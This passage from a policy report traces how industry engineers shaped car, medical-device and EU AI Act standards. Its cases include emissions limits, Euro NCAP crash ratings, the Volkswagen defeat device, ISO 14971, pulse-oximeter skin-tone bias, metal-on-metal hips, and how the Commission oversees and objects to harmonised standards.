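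The companies said the timetable was impossible. At a U.S. Senate hearing with witnesses from General Motors, Ford and Chrysler, a senator complained of having heard "enough of what can't be done to clean up the air". Honda, a smaller competitor, soon weakened the companies' case by developing an engine that met the 1975 limits for carbon monoxide and unburned fuel without a catalytic converter, the device that turns exhaust gases into less harmful ones. The engine was small, so it did not prove that a large American car could meet the same limits by the deadline.

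Most new American cars had catalytic converters by 1975, but the cars had to meet only interim limits. The Environmental Protection Agency granted a year's delay in 1973, and further delays followed, some from Congress. Cars had to meet the original limit for unburned fuel from 1980 and the one for carbon monoxide from 1981, five and six years late. Congress relaxed the limit for nitrogen oxides in 1977, and cars began to meet the original figure only in the mid-1990s.

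Buyers paid for the converters and, in the early 1970s, for extra fuel, because manufacturers reduced emissions by retuning engines in ways that made them less efficient. Oil companies had to supply unleaded petrol because lead ruins the catalyst, but this also reduced people's exposure to lead, which is poisonous.

The 1970 law shows that setting a limit far beyond current practice can bring a technology to market quickly, even if the deadline slips. A committee of carmakers' engineers working by consensus would hardly have proposed a 90 per cent cut. But the law was also risky, because if the catalyst had failed, Congress would have had to abandon the limits or stop the sale of most new cars. Legislators could take that risk partly because they had a simple measure, grams of pollutant per mile, and could postpone the date without giving up the goal.

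### Euro NCAP and the "impossible" fourth star

Euro NCAP, the European New Car Assessment Programme, published its first crash ratings in 1997. Its early backers included public authorities in Britain and Sweden, motoring organisations and consumer groups. It buys or selects cars, crashes them and awards stars. The ratings have no legal force, and a carmaker can still sell a car that gets no stars.

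Euro NCAP's founders set its tests above the legal minimum. In the main frontal test, the car hit a deformable barrier at 64 km/h, while a similar legal test that the EU was then introducing used 56 km/h. Kinetic energy rises with the square of speed, so a car in the Euro NCAP test had to absorb about 30 per cent more energy.

Carmakers attacked the first results. According to Euro NCAP, they claimed the criteria were so severe that no car could ever earn four stars, then the maximum for protecting adults. The Volvo S40 earned four stars in July 1997, five months after the first ratings appeared. Volvo had launched the S40 before the programme published anything, so a car that could meet the criteria was already on sale. The objection may have been sincere, since engineers could not easily know how a rival's car would perform in a new test, but it was wrong, and the regulators could have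 found that out only by testing.

Euro NCAP has since tightened the ratings repeatedly. It added a fifth star, which the Renault Laguna was the first to earn, in 2001. From 2009 it combined the protection of adults, children and pedestrians with safety equipment in a single rating, and later it gave more weight to automatic braking. The Fiat Punto received five stars in 2005 and none in 2017, when Fiat was still selling an updated version of the same car. The car was no more dangerous in a crash than before, but other cars had improved, and the test now rewarded equipment that the Punto lacked.

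The 2026 protocol divides the rating into safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and what happens after a crash. It covers whether drivers can operate basic functions such as indicators and wipers with physical controls instead of a touchscreen, and whether rescuers can get into the car. Euro NCAP plans to update the protocols every three years, so manufacturers know when the next change is coming.

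Ratings can be stricter than law because the penalty for falling short is milder. A legal standard at the four-star level would have banned most cars on the European market in 1997. But ratings work only if buyers see and care about them. They also don't resolve uncertainty about what to measure. In 2007 the US regulator, NHTSA, considered adding a rear-impact test to its own rating programme. Carmakers and other organisations wanted it to study the costs and benefits first, and NHTSA left the test out.

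### When the test is easier than the road

The European legal limit for nitrogen oxides from diesel cars looked strict, but it applied only to a laboratory test in which the car ran on rollers through a fixed sequence of speeds. The limit on these gases, which irritate the lungs and help to form smog, fell from 500 milligrams per kilometre in 2000 to 80 in 2014.

Government delegations and industry experts had developed that sequence, the New European Driving Cycle, through a United Nations body that harmonises vehicle rules. It lasted about twenty minutes, and the car averaged 34 km/h. The car accelerated more gently than in normal driving, taking 26 seconds to reach 50 km/h. The rules also let manufacturers prepare the car favourably, for instance by fully charging the battery beforehand so that the engine did not have to charge it during the test.

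As limits and taxes tightened, carmakers had more reason to use the leeway in the official test. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, found that the gap between official carbon dioxide figures and emissions in everyday driving grew from under 10 per cent in 2001 to about 40 per cent in 2015. The basic test hardly changed in that time, so most of the growth must have come from how companies designed and prepared cars for it.

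The same organisation reported in 2014 that modern diesel cars emitted, on average, about seven times the legal limit for nitrogen oxides when driven on the road. That is around 560 milligrams per kilometre, more than the laboratory limit in 2000.

Carmakers lowered their emissions test results by both legal and fraudulent means. Tuning an engine for the gentle acceleration used in the test was a legal way to exploit a weak procedure. Volkswagen committed fraud by installing software that recognised when a car was being tested, ran the emission controls at full strength during the test, and reduced them on the road. American authorities exposed this in September 2015, after university researchers had driven the cars with portable measuring equipment, and Volkswagen admitted that about 11 million vehicles worldwide had the software. Several manufacturers also reduced emission controls in cool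 weather, a disputed practice that they said protected the engine. The EU's Court of Justice later interpreted the exception for engine protection narrowly and held that such software is unlawful if it operates for most of the year.

Honest companies could also pass the laboratory test with cars that were much dirtier on the road, so better rules against fraud would have caught Volkswagen without closing the wider gap between laboratory and road emissions. Closing that gap required a different test, so from September 2017, new types of car had to undergo an on-road test with portable equipment, in ordinary traffic and a wider range of temperatures. Member states' representatives first agreed to let cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit, or 168 milligrams per kilometre, and lowered this to 1.5 times from 2020. Carmakers had asked for leniency because the portable equipment was less precise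 and redesigning engines takes time. Measurement error could justify only part of the margin.

The on-road test was an improvement, even with the margin. Diesel cars approved under it emitted far less nitrogen oxide in traffic than earlier models. Public evidence of the need for such a test had existed for years. The Commission's own Joint Research Centre had measured the gap between laboratory and on-road emissions with portable equipment by 2011, so the long delay was not due to a lack of expertise outside industry.

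Under the draft of EN 18286, a provider of high-risk AI designs its own test, whereas these carmakers had to use one that others had designed. A shortlisting tool could therefore do well on tidy CVs from past applicants and badly on the ones employers receive, even if nobody intended to deceive.

### What the engineers contributed

Industry engineers did much of the work that made strict rules workable. General Motors sent the regulator proposed corrections to the faulty crash dummy specification and later developed the Hybrid III, a dummy that regulators in many countries adopted. Engineers at carmakers and their suppliers made catalytic converters durable enough for ordinary cars. In the late 1990s, Saab introduced a head restraint that moves forward to meet the occupant's head when their body presses back into the seat.

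The car companies' claims that held up were mostly about specific defects that outsiders could check, such as the faulty crash-test dummy and the danger of early airbags. Their forecasts of what was possible were less reliable. They underestimated what could be done about exhaust emissions and crash protection, and their claims that nobody could reach a given level failed when competitors such as Honda and Volvo reached it. A standards committee could ask for evidence that outsiders can check, and find out what the best firm has achieved before accepting that a limit is out of reach.

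Carmakers also disagreed among themselves. Mercedes-Benz supported a stricter seat rule, which might have cost it less than its rivals because of how it already built its seats.

These histories are famous because something went badly wrong or surprisingly well, so they are a poor guide to how often either happens. Many SAE documents have probably been sensible rules that nobody had reason to write about. A fairer sample would be every standard that the US government issued in February 1967, with a record of how far each was from practice at the time and how it has changed since. FMVSS 207 would count as a rule that stayed the same, while FMVSS 208, issued the same day, went from requiring belts to requiring airbags.

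Car regulators also had advantages that are hard to reproduce for AI. Deaths and pollution are easy to measure, and a laboratory can buy a car and crash it without the manufacturer's help. But American agencies still rely on industry standards. NHTSA notes that a 1995 law requires them to use standards from voluntary bodies such as SAE where these are available, or explain to Congress why they have not.

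## Case histories from medical devices

Medical devices resemble high-risk AI more closely than cars do, because the EU regulates both through essential requirements and harmonised standards, and manufacturers' engineers sit on the committees that write the standards. The standards for a risk management procedure, a blood-oxygen monitor and an artificial hip each required less than the law did or less than patients needed.

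### A standard that let manufacturers weigh cost

ISO 14971 describes how a manufacturer should manage the risks of a medical device. The manufacturer lists the hazards, estimates how likely and serious the harm would be, reduces the risks, judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and keeps monitoring the device after sale. ISO published the first edition in 2000, and the EU harmonised it soon after. Dave Osborn, who managed international standards at Philips, recalled in Pharma IQ's *What Does Annex Z of EN/ISO 14971* that everyone then understood the standard to fulfil the law's general requirements on risk.

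The main EU directive on medical devices required manufacturers to eliminate or reduce risks "as far as possible". But the guidance in ISO 14971 described reducing them "as low as reasonably practicable", which lets a company stop when further reductions would cost too much for the safety they add.

Suppose a pump for painkillers gives a dangerous overdose to one patient in 100,000, and each pump treats 100 patients before it wears out. A second sensor would halve the risk and add €200 to the cost of each pump. For every 100,000 patients, the manufacturer would spend €200,000 to prevent half an overdose, or €400,000 per overdose prevented. Under the standard's guidance, it could argue that this was too much. Under a strict reading of the directive, it would have to add the sensor. But a third sensor might halve the risk again at €800,000 per overdose prevented, and the directive did not specify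 where to stop. (The numbers are invented.)

After the European elections of 2009, responsibility for medical devices moved from the Commission's industry department to its health and consumers department. Osborn and Chuck Sidebottom, his counterpart at Medtronic, thought the new officials had interpreted the old wording differently. In October 2010, a broad majority of ISO's voting members confirmed ISO 14971 without changes. The next month, the Commission formally objected to 11 device standards, including ISO 14971. It wanted the standards bodies to change them or companies to stop citing them, according to RAJ Devices' *European Commission formally objects to device and IVD standards*.

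CEN responded with a new European edition, CEN's *Medical devices* (2012), in which it left the standard's own text unchanged and added annexes on how that text departed from the law. The annex for the main directive lists seven departures:

| Topic | ISO 14971 | The directive, as the annex interprets it |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible risks | The manufacturer may disregard them | It must reduce every risk and weigh all of them against the benefit |
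| Acceptable risk | The manufacturer appears free to set the threshold | It may not apply a threshold before reducing and weighing the risks |
| Cost | May limit how far the manufacturer reduces a risk | May not |
| Weighing risk against benefit | Necessary only if the remaining risk exceeds the manufacturer's threshold | Always necessary |
| Kinds of safety measure | The manufacturer may stop after one if the risk is then acceptable | It must use every kind that improves safety |
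| Safe design | The term has no definition | Covers both design and construction |
| Safety information for users | Counts as reducing the risk | Does not count |

The annex says that following the standard does not fully satisfy any of the directive's essential requirements. It also says that, in the authorities' experience, manufacturers who use the standard comply better with the law, and that the authorities strongly recommend using it. This is good evidence that the manufacturers' expertise was useful. The directive set a goal, and engineers supplied an orderly way to find hazards and document what a company had done about them. The problem was that ISO 14971 let the manufacturer decide when a device was safe enough, as JTC 21's draft on AI risk management still does.

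### Twelve years to settle four words

Osborn said the new annexes caused "great confusion". Sidebottom pointed out that, on one reading, almost no device on the European market satisfied the law, although patients were safely using millions of devices every day. The notified bodies, which had to check devices, were uncertain too. Team-NB (2015), an association of these bodies, told manufacturers which steps its members planned to verify.

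A working group then offered a compromise in the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Consensus Paper for the Interpretation and Application of Annexes Z* (2014). Twelve of the working group's 18 members came from manufacturers or their associations, including three from Philips, and the other six came from notified bodies. None represented patients, doctors or hospitals.

The group had a respectable legal argument for considering cost. A recital that had been in the directive since its adoption called for interpreting references to reducing risk in the light of "technical and economical considerations compatible with a high level of protection". The group also argued that endless risk reduction could make devices unaffordable for many patients. It proposed that manufacturers could usually stop reducing risk once they met a harmonised standard for that type of device or, if none existed,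 another recognised standard.

This would have given manufacturers and inspectors a definite stopping point, but it would also have returned the question to the standards committees. If those committees had based their limits on current practice, "as far as possible" would have meant as far as the industry already went. The Commission did not accept the paper.

Legislators settled the meaning of "as far as possible" in the EU's medical device regulation of 2017, which began to apply in May 2021. They kept the phrase and defined it as reducing risks as far as possible without worsening the balance of benefit and risk. A pump manufacturer may therefore leave out another sensor if the sensor would cause dangerous breakdowns or delay urgent treatment, but not solely because it costs €200.

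The ISO committee also changed its text. ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the third edition of ISO 14971, still lets manufacturers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, but requires them to base these on the regulations that apply where they sell the device. BSI's *European standard for risk management of medical devices is amended* explains that the amended European version has the same technical content. CEN-CENELEC (2021) added an annex linking that version to the new regulation, and the Commission cited the amended standard in May 2022, eleven and a half years after the objection.

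A committee with many manufacturers on it settled on a weaker duty in ISO 14971 than the EU directive contained. The authorities overlooked the difference until officials compared the two texts, about nine years after the EU first harmonised the standard. Neither side in the dispute produced a case in which a patient was harmed because a company followed the standard instead of the directive. The committee was writing for use worldwide, so the mismatch alone does not show that it intended to weaken European law.

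### How ten volunteers can hide an error

A pulse oximeter is a small device, usually clipped to a fingertip, that estimates how much oxygen the blood is carrying. It shines red and infrared light through the skin. Oxygen-rich blood absorbs relatively more infrared light, while oxygen-poor blood absorbs more red light. Manufacturers calibrate the device on volunteers so that it can convert the measured light into an oxygen reading. Skin pigment also absorbs light, which can distort the reading.

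To test an oximeter's accuracy, a laboratory gives healthy adults air with less and less oxygen. At each stage, technicians compare the oximeter's reading with a blood sample from an artery. The international standard for these devices, ISO 80601-2-61, required at least ten volunteers and 200 pairs of readings, according to Open Critical Care's *Oxygen FAQ*. The pairs had to be spread evenly between 70 and 100 per cent saturation, the share of the blood's haemoglobin that is carrying oxygen.

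The laboratory then calculates a single figure for the typical size of the error:

*A* = √(sum of (oximeter reading − blood reading)² ÷ number of pairs)

The 2017 edition of the standard limited *A* to at most 4 percentage points. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) 2013 guidance recommended a limit of 3 points for ordinary finger clips.

The FDA also recommended that at least 15 per cent of the volunteers, and no fewer than two, have dark skin. It did not define dark skin, and *Reducing global inequities in medical oxygen access*, the report of a Lancet commission, criticises this omission. Accounts differ on whether the 2017 ISO standard set any requirement on skin tone. *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements* reports that it required two dark-skinned volunteers out of ten. *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*,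 a study of the devices that England's health service used to monitor covid patients at home, reports that the standard set no such requirement.

Even with two dark-skinned volunteers, a biased device could pass easily. Suppose an oximeter is right on average for eight light-skinned volunteers, with random errors of about 2 points. For two dark-skinned volunteers it has the same random errors but also reads 3 points too high on average. The mean squared error is 2² = 4 for the first group and 3² + 2² = 13 for the second. Weighted by the number of people, this gives:

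*A* = √(0.8 × 4 + 0.2 × 13) = √5.8 ≈ 2.4

The device passes both limits, and it would still pass if half the volunteers had dark skin, because *A* would rise only to 2.9. So recruiting more dark-skinned volunteers is not enough, and someone also has to compare the results between groups. The study of home oximeters likewise found that the standard's measure was insensitive to differences by skin tone that might matter clinically. An average can hide how well a device works for a minority of patients, just as a CV-ranking tool's overall accuracy can hide how accurate it is for women.

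### What hospital records revealed

Researchers knew of the problem long before it became a public issue. In *Effects of skin pigmentation on pulse oximeter accuracy at low saturation* (2005), Philip Bickler and colleagues compared 11 volunteers with dark skin and 10 with light skin. When true saturation was between 60 and 70 per cent, the three oximeters they tested read on average about 3.6 points too high in the dark-skinned group and 0.4 points too high in the light-skinned group. The experiment was carefully controlled, but it involved few people and oxygen levels so low that most patients would already be in obvious danger.

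Michael Sjoding and colleagues (2020), in *Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement*, showed that the error also occurred at readings that doctors consider reassuring. They used existing hospital records to match oximeter readings with arterial blood tests taken within ten minutes. At the University of Michigan's hospital, they had 10,789 pairs from 1,333 White and 276 Black patients who were receiving extra oxygen between January and July 2020. When the oximeter read 92 to 96 per cent, the blood test showed a true saturation below 88 per cent in 11.7 per cent of cases for Black patients and 3.6 per cent for White patients.

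A repeat of the comparison used intensive care records from 178 American hospitals in 2014 and 2015, which contained 37,308 pairs of readings from 8,392 patients. Oximeters missed low oxygen in both groups, but nearly three times as often in Black patients (17.0 per cent) as in White patients (6.2 per cent).

Such an error can change a patient's treatment. *The Silent Saboteur*, a teaching case for doctors, describes how a hospital might send home a Black patient whose oxygen reading is 92 per cent but whose true level is dangerously low. Doctors also use oxygen thresholds to decide who gets oxygen at home.

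The hospital records were limited evidence. They listed patients' race but not their skin colour, and they could not show which brands of oximeter produced the errors. A very ill patient's oxygen level can also change in ten minutes. A later study, *Accuracy and Bias of Pulse Oximetry in the Intensive Care Unit*, found no clear evidence of bias by skin tone in three oximeters, although its estimates were too uncertain to rule out a small effect. Errors were more strongly associated with low saturation and old age. Two of the three devices failed to meet the FDA's 2013 accuracy criteria on these patients. Passing a test on ten healthy adults may therefore be a poor guide to a device's accuracy in intensive care, whatever the patient's skin colour.

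### A larger test and the dispute over its size

The FDA warned doctors and patients in February 2021 that skin pigment and other factors could affect pulse oximeter readings. It then funded two hospital studies, held two meetings of outside advisers and published a discussion paper, according to the timeline in the agency's *Pulse Oximeters*. MedTech Dive reported that the FDA missed its fiscal year 2024 target for issuing draft guidance. The agency issued the draft in January 2025.

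Under that draft, FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a manufacturer would test a new oximeter on at least 150 people and collect at least 3,000 pairs of readings. The laboratory would use a ten-step colour chart to assign volunteers to three skin-tone groups, each with at least a quarter of the volunteers, and would also measure their skin colour with an instrument. The overall error would have to be below 3 points. The largest difference in average error between groups would have to be below 1.5 points when true saturation was above 85 per cent, and below 3.5 points when it was lower. The biased device in the example above would fail the 1.5-point limit.

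The Medical Device Manufacturers Association, an American trade group, objected to the FDA's figure of 150 volunteers. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reported that the association called the figure arbitrary, complained that the FDA had derived it from a device that barely met the criteria, and asked for the 24 volunteers in the draft ISO revision instead. The ISO draft required six of the 24 to be from the three darkest steps of the colour chart and six from the lightest.

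If an oximeter's average error varies from person to person by about 1.5 points, a study with six people in each group can measure the difference between groups only to within roughly 1.7 points either way. If the true difference is only half a point, the study still can't rule out a difference of 2.2 points, so a good device would usually fail to prove that it met the FDA's limit of 1.5. With 38 people in each group, about a quarter of 150, the margin shrinks to 0.7 points and the same device would usually pass. A test with 24 volunteers works only if the standard accepts the measured difference without such strong statistical proof, and then a biased device might pass by luck.

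The manufacturers were partly right, though. For devices with very consistent readings, 150 volunteers may be more than is statistically necessary, and the FDA's draft allows studies to adjust their size as results come in. Large tests also cost small manufacturers as much as they cost large ones. The association's argument supports letting the number of volunteers depend on how much a device's readings vary, but it is a weak reason to set it at 24 for every device.

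The ISO committee published its revision in April 2026. ISO's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026) lists the main changes, which include more volunteers, a more diverse mix of skin tones, a tighter limit on overall error and a compulsory comparison between groups. The committee describes its requirements as "achievable within the limits of existing technology". That is a modest aim, since the FDA expected some oximeters already on sale to meet its own new criteria without major hardware or software changes.

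In the United States the stricter test is still a draft and would not bind manufacturers even when final. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* already included pulse oximeters. In October 2026 the agency put the final guidance on its second-tier list for the following year, which covers guidance it will publish if resources permit (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*). The draft also leaves out wellness oximeters, which include many of those sold in pharmacies and online.

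### Was it capture or a blind spot?

It would be hard to prove that the oximeter case was capture under Carpenter and Moss's definition. The earlier standard had no bias test for manufacturers to weaken, and no published evidence shows that they campaigned to keep one out before 2020. The FDA, which had its own scientists and did not sell oximeters, recommended much the same small test. One of its engineers, Sandy Weininger, also led the ISO revision and co-chaired the working group with Bob Kopotic, according to their slides, *ISO/IEC Oximeters Joint Working Group*. Regulators and manufacturers apparently both assumed that one accuracy figure was enough.

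"Blind spot" is too kind a term for the whole period, because by 2005 anyone on the committee could have read that some oximeters overestimated oxygen in people with dark skin. In 2013 the FDA asked for two volunteers with dark skin, which suggests that it recognised the issue, but two were too few to measure it. From then on, the problem was more a lack of urgency than of knowledge. The people at greatest risk had no obvious way to know that their readings were wrong, so they could hardly complain to a standards body.

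Manufacturers' expertise was essential to the device and to the test. Their engineers worked out how to extract a weak pulse signal from a moving finger and how to calibrate it against blood samples. Manufacturers can also help reduce the bias. Medtronic has obtained FDA clearance for a processor designed to give more consistent readings across skin tones, though its press release does not replace an outside test, which independent laboratories can do. *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* reports tests of 34 oximeters in groups of at least 24 healthy adults, at least a quarter of them with dark skin.

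Academic doctors turned a known laboratory finding into a public issue, using data that hospitals had collected for other reasons. The ISO committee published a better standard more than five years later, 21 years after the 2005 experiment.

### Hips that wore well in the laboratory

An artificial hip consists of a ball, usually on a metal stem in the thigh bone, and a cup in the pelvis. For decades surgeons mostly used plastic cups, but particles from the worn plastic can make the surrounding bone dissolve. In the 1990s and 2000s manufacturers revived an older idea and made both ball and cup from a cobalt-chromium alloy. In laboratory tests these metal-on-metal hips wore far less. Manufacturers could also make the ball larger, so it was less likely to slip out of the cup.

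ISO 14242-1, published in 2002, describes how laboratories measure wear in an artificial hip using a simulator, but it sets no maximum for wear. The machine bends and turns the joint as if a person were walking, while pressing the parts together with up to 3,000 newtons, about four times the weight of a 76-kilogram adult. Diluted calf serum replaces the natural joint fluid. The test runs for five million steps, or roughly five years of walking, and technicians weigh the parts at intervals to see how much material has worn away.

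In this test the cup is well aligned and the ball stays centred in it, so a thin film of fluid can keep the metal surfaces mostly apart. In patients, a surgeon may place the cup too steeply, or the ball may move slightly out of the cup as the leg swings and strike the rim when the heel lands. The load then falls on a narrow strip near the edge, the film breaks down and the metal wears much faster. The released particles and metal ions can destroy muscle and bone around the joint. A small amount of metal debris can do this, so comparing its volume with that of plastic debris gave false reassurance.

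A harsher test was available two years before the ISO standard. In 2000 Jim Nevelos and colleagues, in *Microseparation of the centers of alumina-alumina artificial hip joints during simulator testing*, described how to let the ball separate slightly from the cup at each step. Unlike the usual test, their method reproduced the wear that surgeons had seen on ceramic hips removed from patients. The paper concerned ceramic, and a single paper doesn't establish a reliable common method, so the committee had some excuse for starting with ordinary walking. But its members could have known that the ordinary test missed an important kind of wear.

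DePuy, owned by Johnson & Johnson, began selling its metal-on-metal ASR hip in 2003. Surgeons used one version to cap the patient's own thigh bone and another as a full replacement. The ASR had an unusually shallow cup, which allowed more movement but brought the ball closer to the edge. As a result, the implant tolerated a poorly angled cup less well. A laboratory testing it under the standard conditions, with perfect alignment, would have seen little of this weakness.

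### How registries found the failures

A national joint registry records the brand and date of every hip implant, and any later operation to replace it. Statisticians can then compare how many hips of each brand need replacing within a given number of years. Sweden started its hip registry in 1979, Australia in 1999, and England and Wales in 2003.

A single hospital could not have done this well. Suppose 13 per cent of one implant's patients need a replacement within five years, against 3 per cent for a good implant. A surgeon who has used the poor implant 40 times would see about five failures instead of one, and might blame bad luck or the patients' bones. In a registry with 4,000 such patients, the difference would be 520 failures instead of 120, which chance cannot explain. (The 13 per cent is close to the real figure for the ASR, but the other numbers are invented.)

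In 2007 the Australian registry found that one version of DePuy's ASR hip implant, which caps the thigh bone, needed replacing more often than expected. DePuy withdrew the ASR in Australia in December 2009. In 2010, data from England and Wales showed that about 12 per cent of patients with that version and 13 per cent with the full replacement needed another operation within five years. DePuy recalled both versions worldwide that August, by which time about 93,000 people had received one.

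The results looked worse with longer follow-up. David Langton and colleagues (2011), in *Accelerating failure rate of the ASR total hip replacement*, followed 505 ASR implants and estimated that 25 per cent of the capped hips and 49 per cent of the full replacements would fail within six years. These patients came from a small group of surgeons, so the rates may not apply elsewhere. The New York Times reported in 2013 that the manufacturer's internal analysis, carried out after the recall, had estimated that nearly 40 per cent would fail within five years. That was about three times the figure that had led to the recall.

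Registry data also showed that the problem extended beyond one brand. *Failure rates of stemmed metal-on-metal hip replacements* (Alison Smith and colleagues, 2012) analysed 402,051 hip replacements in England and Wales, of which 31,171 were metal-on-metal with a stem. Within five years, surgeons had replaced 6.2 per cent of the metal-on-metal hips. For a 60-year-old woman, the estimated rate was 6.1 per cent with a 46-millimetre metal ball in a metal cup, against 1.6 per cent with a 28-millimetre metal ball in a plastic cup. Larger balls failed more often than smaller ones in metal-on-metal hips, but less often in ceramic hips. This suggests that the combination of metal and size caused the failures, and makes it less likely that surgeons had simply chosen large balls for difficult patients.

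However, registries are slow and incomplete. They count operations, so a patient in pain who avoids surgery appears as a success. Publicity can make surgeons quicker to operate, which raises the apparent failure rate of an implant already under suspicion. A registry can detect a failure only after it has happened to many people. The first warning about the ASR came four years after its launch, and the worldwide recall came three years later.

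In 2018, ISO published ISO 14242-4, a test for artificial hips with badly positioned parts. This was eight years after the ASR recall and eighteen years after Nevelos and colleagues had described a way to separate the ball from the cup. In 2016, the FDA began requiring makers of metal-on-metal total hips to provide evidence of safety and effectiveness before selling them. Until then, a company could usually get clearance by showing that its hip was substantially equivalent to one already on the market.

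No public evidence shows that DePuy or its competitors kept the harsher test out of the 2002 standard. A committee that wants laboratories to get comparable results has good reason to choose one simple, repeatable movement, as the designers of the European driving cycle did. Manufacturers' engineers also helped to build the simulators, learned to shape metal to within thousandths of a millimetre, and developed plastics that wear much more slowly than the old ones. Those plastics let surgeons avoid most of the problem that metal cups were meant to solve.

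### What a registry for AI would have to record

Hip registries and the oximeter study both depended on records that existed independently of the manufacturer. When a hip implant fails, the patient has another operation, which the hospital has to document. Doctors had ordered arterial blood tests for other reasons, and comparing the results with oximeter readings revealed the oximeters' errors. In both cases, researchers could also identify the patients and, for hips, the exact product.

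The AI Act creates an EU database in which providers register most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. The database contains information about the systems but does not track what happens to the people they affect. Providers must report serious incidents, but only after someone has noticed one and linked it to the system.

Hospitals could probably keep a useful registry for AI that reads X-rays, logging each result and later comparing it with the patient's diagnosis. A registry for recruitment software would be harder to keep. An employer learns whether the people it hired were good at the job, but learns nothing about the applicants whom a CV-ranking tool rejected. To find wrongful rejections, somebody would have to interview or hire a random sample of low-ranked applicants, or track how they did elsewhere. Both registries would need to record the software's name and version, because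 a provider can change an AI system every few weeks, whereas an implanted hip stays the same.

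## What courts, the Commission and the Ombudsman found about public oversight

In the hip and oximeter cases, outsiders exposed the weaknesses after hospitals had used the products for years. Public authorities can examine a harmonised standard before it takes legal effect. Two rulings of the EU Court of Justice partly determine how far they must do so and how much the public may see.

### Two rulings on the legal status of standards

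The earlier case arose after James Elliott Construction built a youth centre in Dublin on crushed stone supplied by Irish Asphalt. The stone contained pyrite, a mineral that swells when it reacts with air and water, and the floors and ceilings cracked. The builder sued, and part of the dispute concerned a harmonised standard for such stone. Ireland's Supreme Court asked the Court of Justice whether it could interpret the standard, which a private body had written.

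In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU Court of Justice ruled that it could interpret harmonised standards. It reasoned that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law because the Commission requests it, monitors the work and gives it legal effect by publishing a reference to it. The Court did not examine whether the standard for stone was good enough, and it held that the standard did not bind the Irish courts in a contract dispute between two companies.

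The drafters of a harmonised standard do not have the final say on what it means. If a provider and an authority disagree about "best practices" in EN 18286, for instance, a national court can ask the Court of Justice to interpret the phrase. The judges could clarify an ambiguous clause, but they would be unlikely to add an error limit that the committee had left out.

The later case began when Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit, and Right to Know, an Irish one, asked the Commission for copies of four harmonised standards. Three were about toys, and one described a test for nickel in products that touch the skin. The Commission refused in order to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which fund part of their work by selling such documents. A lower EU court upheld the refusal in 2021.

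In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), the Court of Justice overturned the Commission's refusal to disclose harmonised standards. EU institutions may withhold documents to protect commercial interests unless there is an overriding public interest in disclosure. The Court found such an interest because people must be able to find out what the law requires. It did not decide whether copyright protects harmonised standards. The Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law. EN 18286, the first AI standard, was cited in October 2026, so that duty should cover it too.

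Both rulings were about finished standards, but *James Elliott Construction* also addresses how standards are developed. According to the ruling, the Commission must subject the standards bodies' work to "detailed monitoring". Teresa Anjinho, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, quoted this passage in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, a letter to the Commission's president.

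### The Commission's powers from request to citation

The Commission has the most freedom when it writes the request. It can choose the topics and ask for test methods or specific levels of performance. Once CEN and CENELEC accept the request, they must report to the Commission every six months on their progress and on how they have helped small firms and civil society take part.

During drafting, the Commission relies on its observers in JTC 21, who have no vote. In February 2026 it had seven, five of them from the AI Office unit that supervises the Act. The Commission says that when it relied on outside consultants instead, it often discovered problems only after the standards bodies had offered a finished text for citation.

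These officials have less scope to object when a draft complies with the law but requires too little. The Commission maintains that it is not allowed to interfere with the technical content as long as the standards bodies follow the proper procedure and the text complies with the law. The officials also cannot look up the experts' employers, so they might not notice if several speakers worked for the same company.

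After the standards bodies adopt a standard, the Commission decides whether to cite it. For AI, it has chosen to have its own staff, from the AI Office and the Joint Research Centre, review standards with the same checklist as in its February 2025 review. They are to assess whether the standard offers "a guaranteed level of protection" with regard to the Act's essential requirements, and whether it complies with the request.

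This review is the strongest check on the content of a standard, and the Commission has been willing to reject standards. It refused to cite the standard for lift buttons and ruled out ISO/IEC 42001 for quality management. Reviewers compare a standard with the law, so they can easily see if it omits a duty to report serious incidents. But if the law requires "an appropriate level of accuracy" and the standard tells providers to choose and justify a level, the law gives no number for comparison, and the reviewers would have to decide for themselves what is appropriate.

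Officials compared ISO 14971 with the directive and found that the standard let manufacturers weigh cost where the directive did not. The same kind of comparison might not have revealed the fault in the old oximeter standard, which averaged the errors over all the volunteers. To find that fault, a reviewer would have had to know the research on skin colour or ask for the results by group.

### Objecting to a standard

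A member state or the European Parliament that lodges a formal objection must explain in detail how the standard falls short of the law. The Commission then consults specialists and decides. It can refuse, withdraw or restrict a citation, for example by excluding a single clause from the presumption of conformity.

A formal objection concerns the substance of a standard and can come after years of use, when evidence of harm may exist. It has two practical weaknesses: the institution that approved the standard also rules on the objection, and a consumer group that finds a weak clause has to persuade a government or the Parliament to raise one. The group may know from the published text that the clause is weak, but without the minutes it cannot show whether the committee considered something stronger.

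A successful objection may also take years to produce a better standard. After the Commission objected to ISO 14971 in 2010, under the earlier rules, CEN listed the gaps in annexes in 2012, but the ISO committee did not revise the standard's own text until 2019. Meanwhile, manufacturers still needed a way to manage risk, and authorities continued to recommend the standard they had criticised. If the Commission withdrew an AI standard, providers would lose an established route to compliance, and vendors of biometric systems might also have to pay for an outside assessment. Officials therefore have a reason to restrict a standard rather than withdraw it.

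### Common specifications under Article 41

The Commission can bypass the committee by writing common specifications. Under Article 41 of the AI Act, it may do this for the requirements on high-risk systems if it has requested a harmonised standard and at least one of the following is true:

- no European standards body accepted the request
- the standards did not arrive by the deadline
- the standards do not adequately address concerns about fundamental rights
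- the standards do not comply with the request

There must also be no cited standard covering the same requirements, and no prospect of one within a reasonable period. The Commission has to consult the Act's advisory forum, which includes industry and civil society, and committees of member states' representatives also have a say. Providers that follow a common specification get the presumption of conformity, while others must show that their own solutions are at least equivalent. When the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it has to repeal the common specification.

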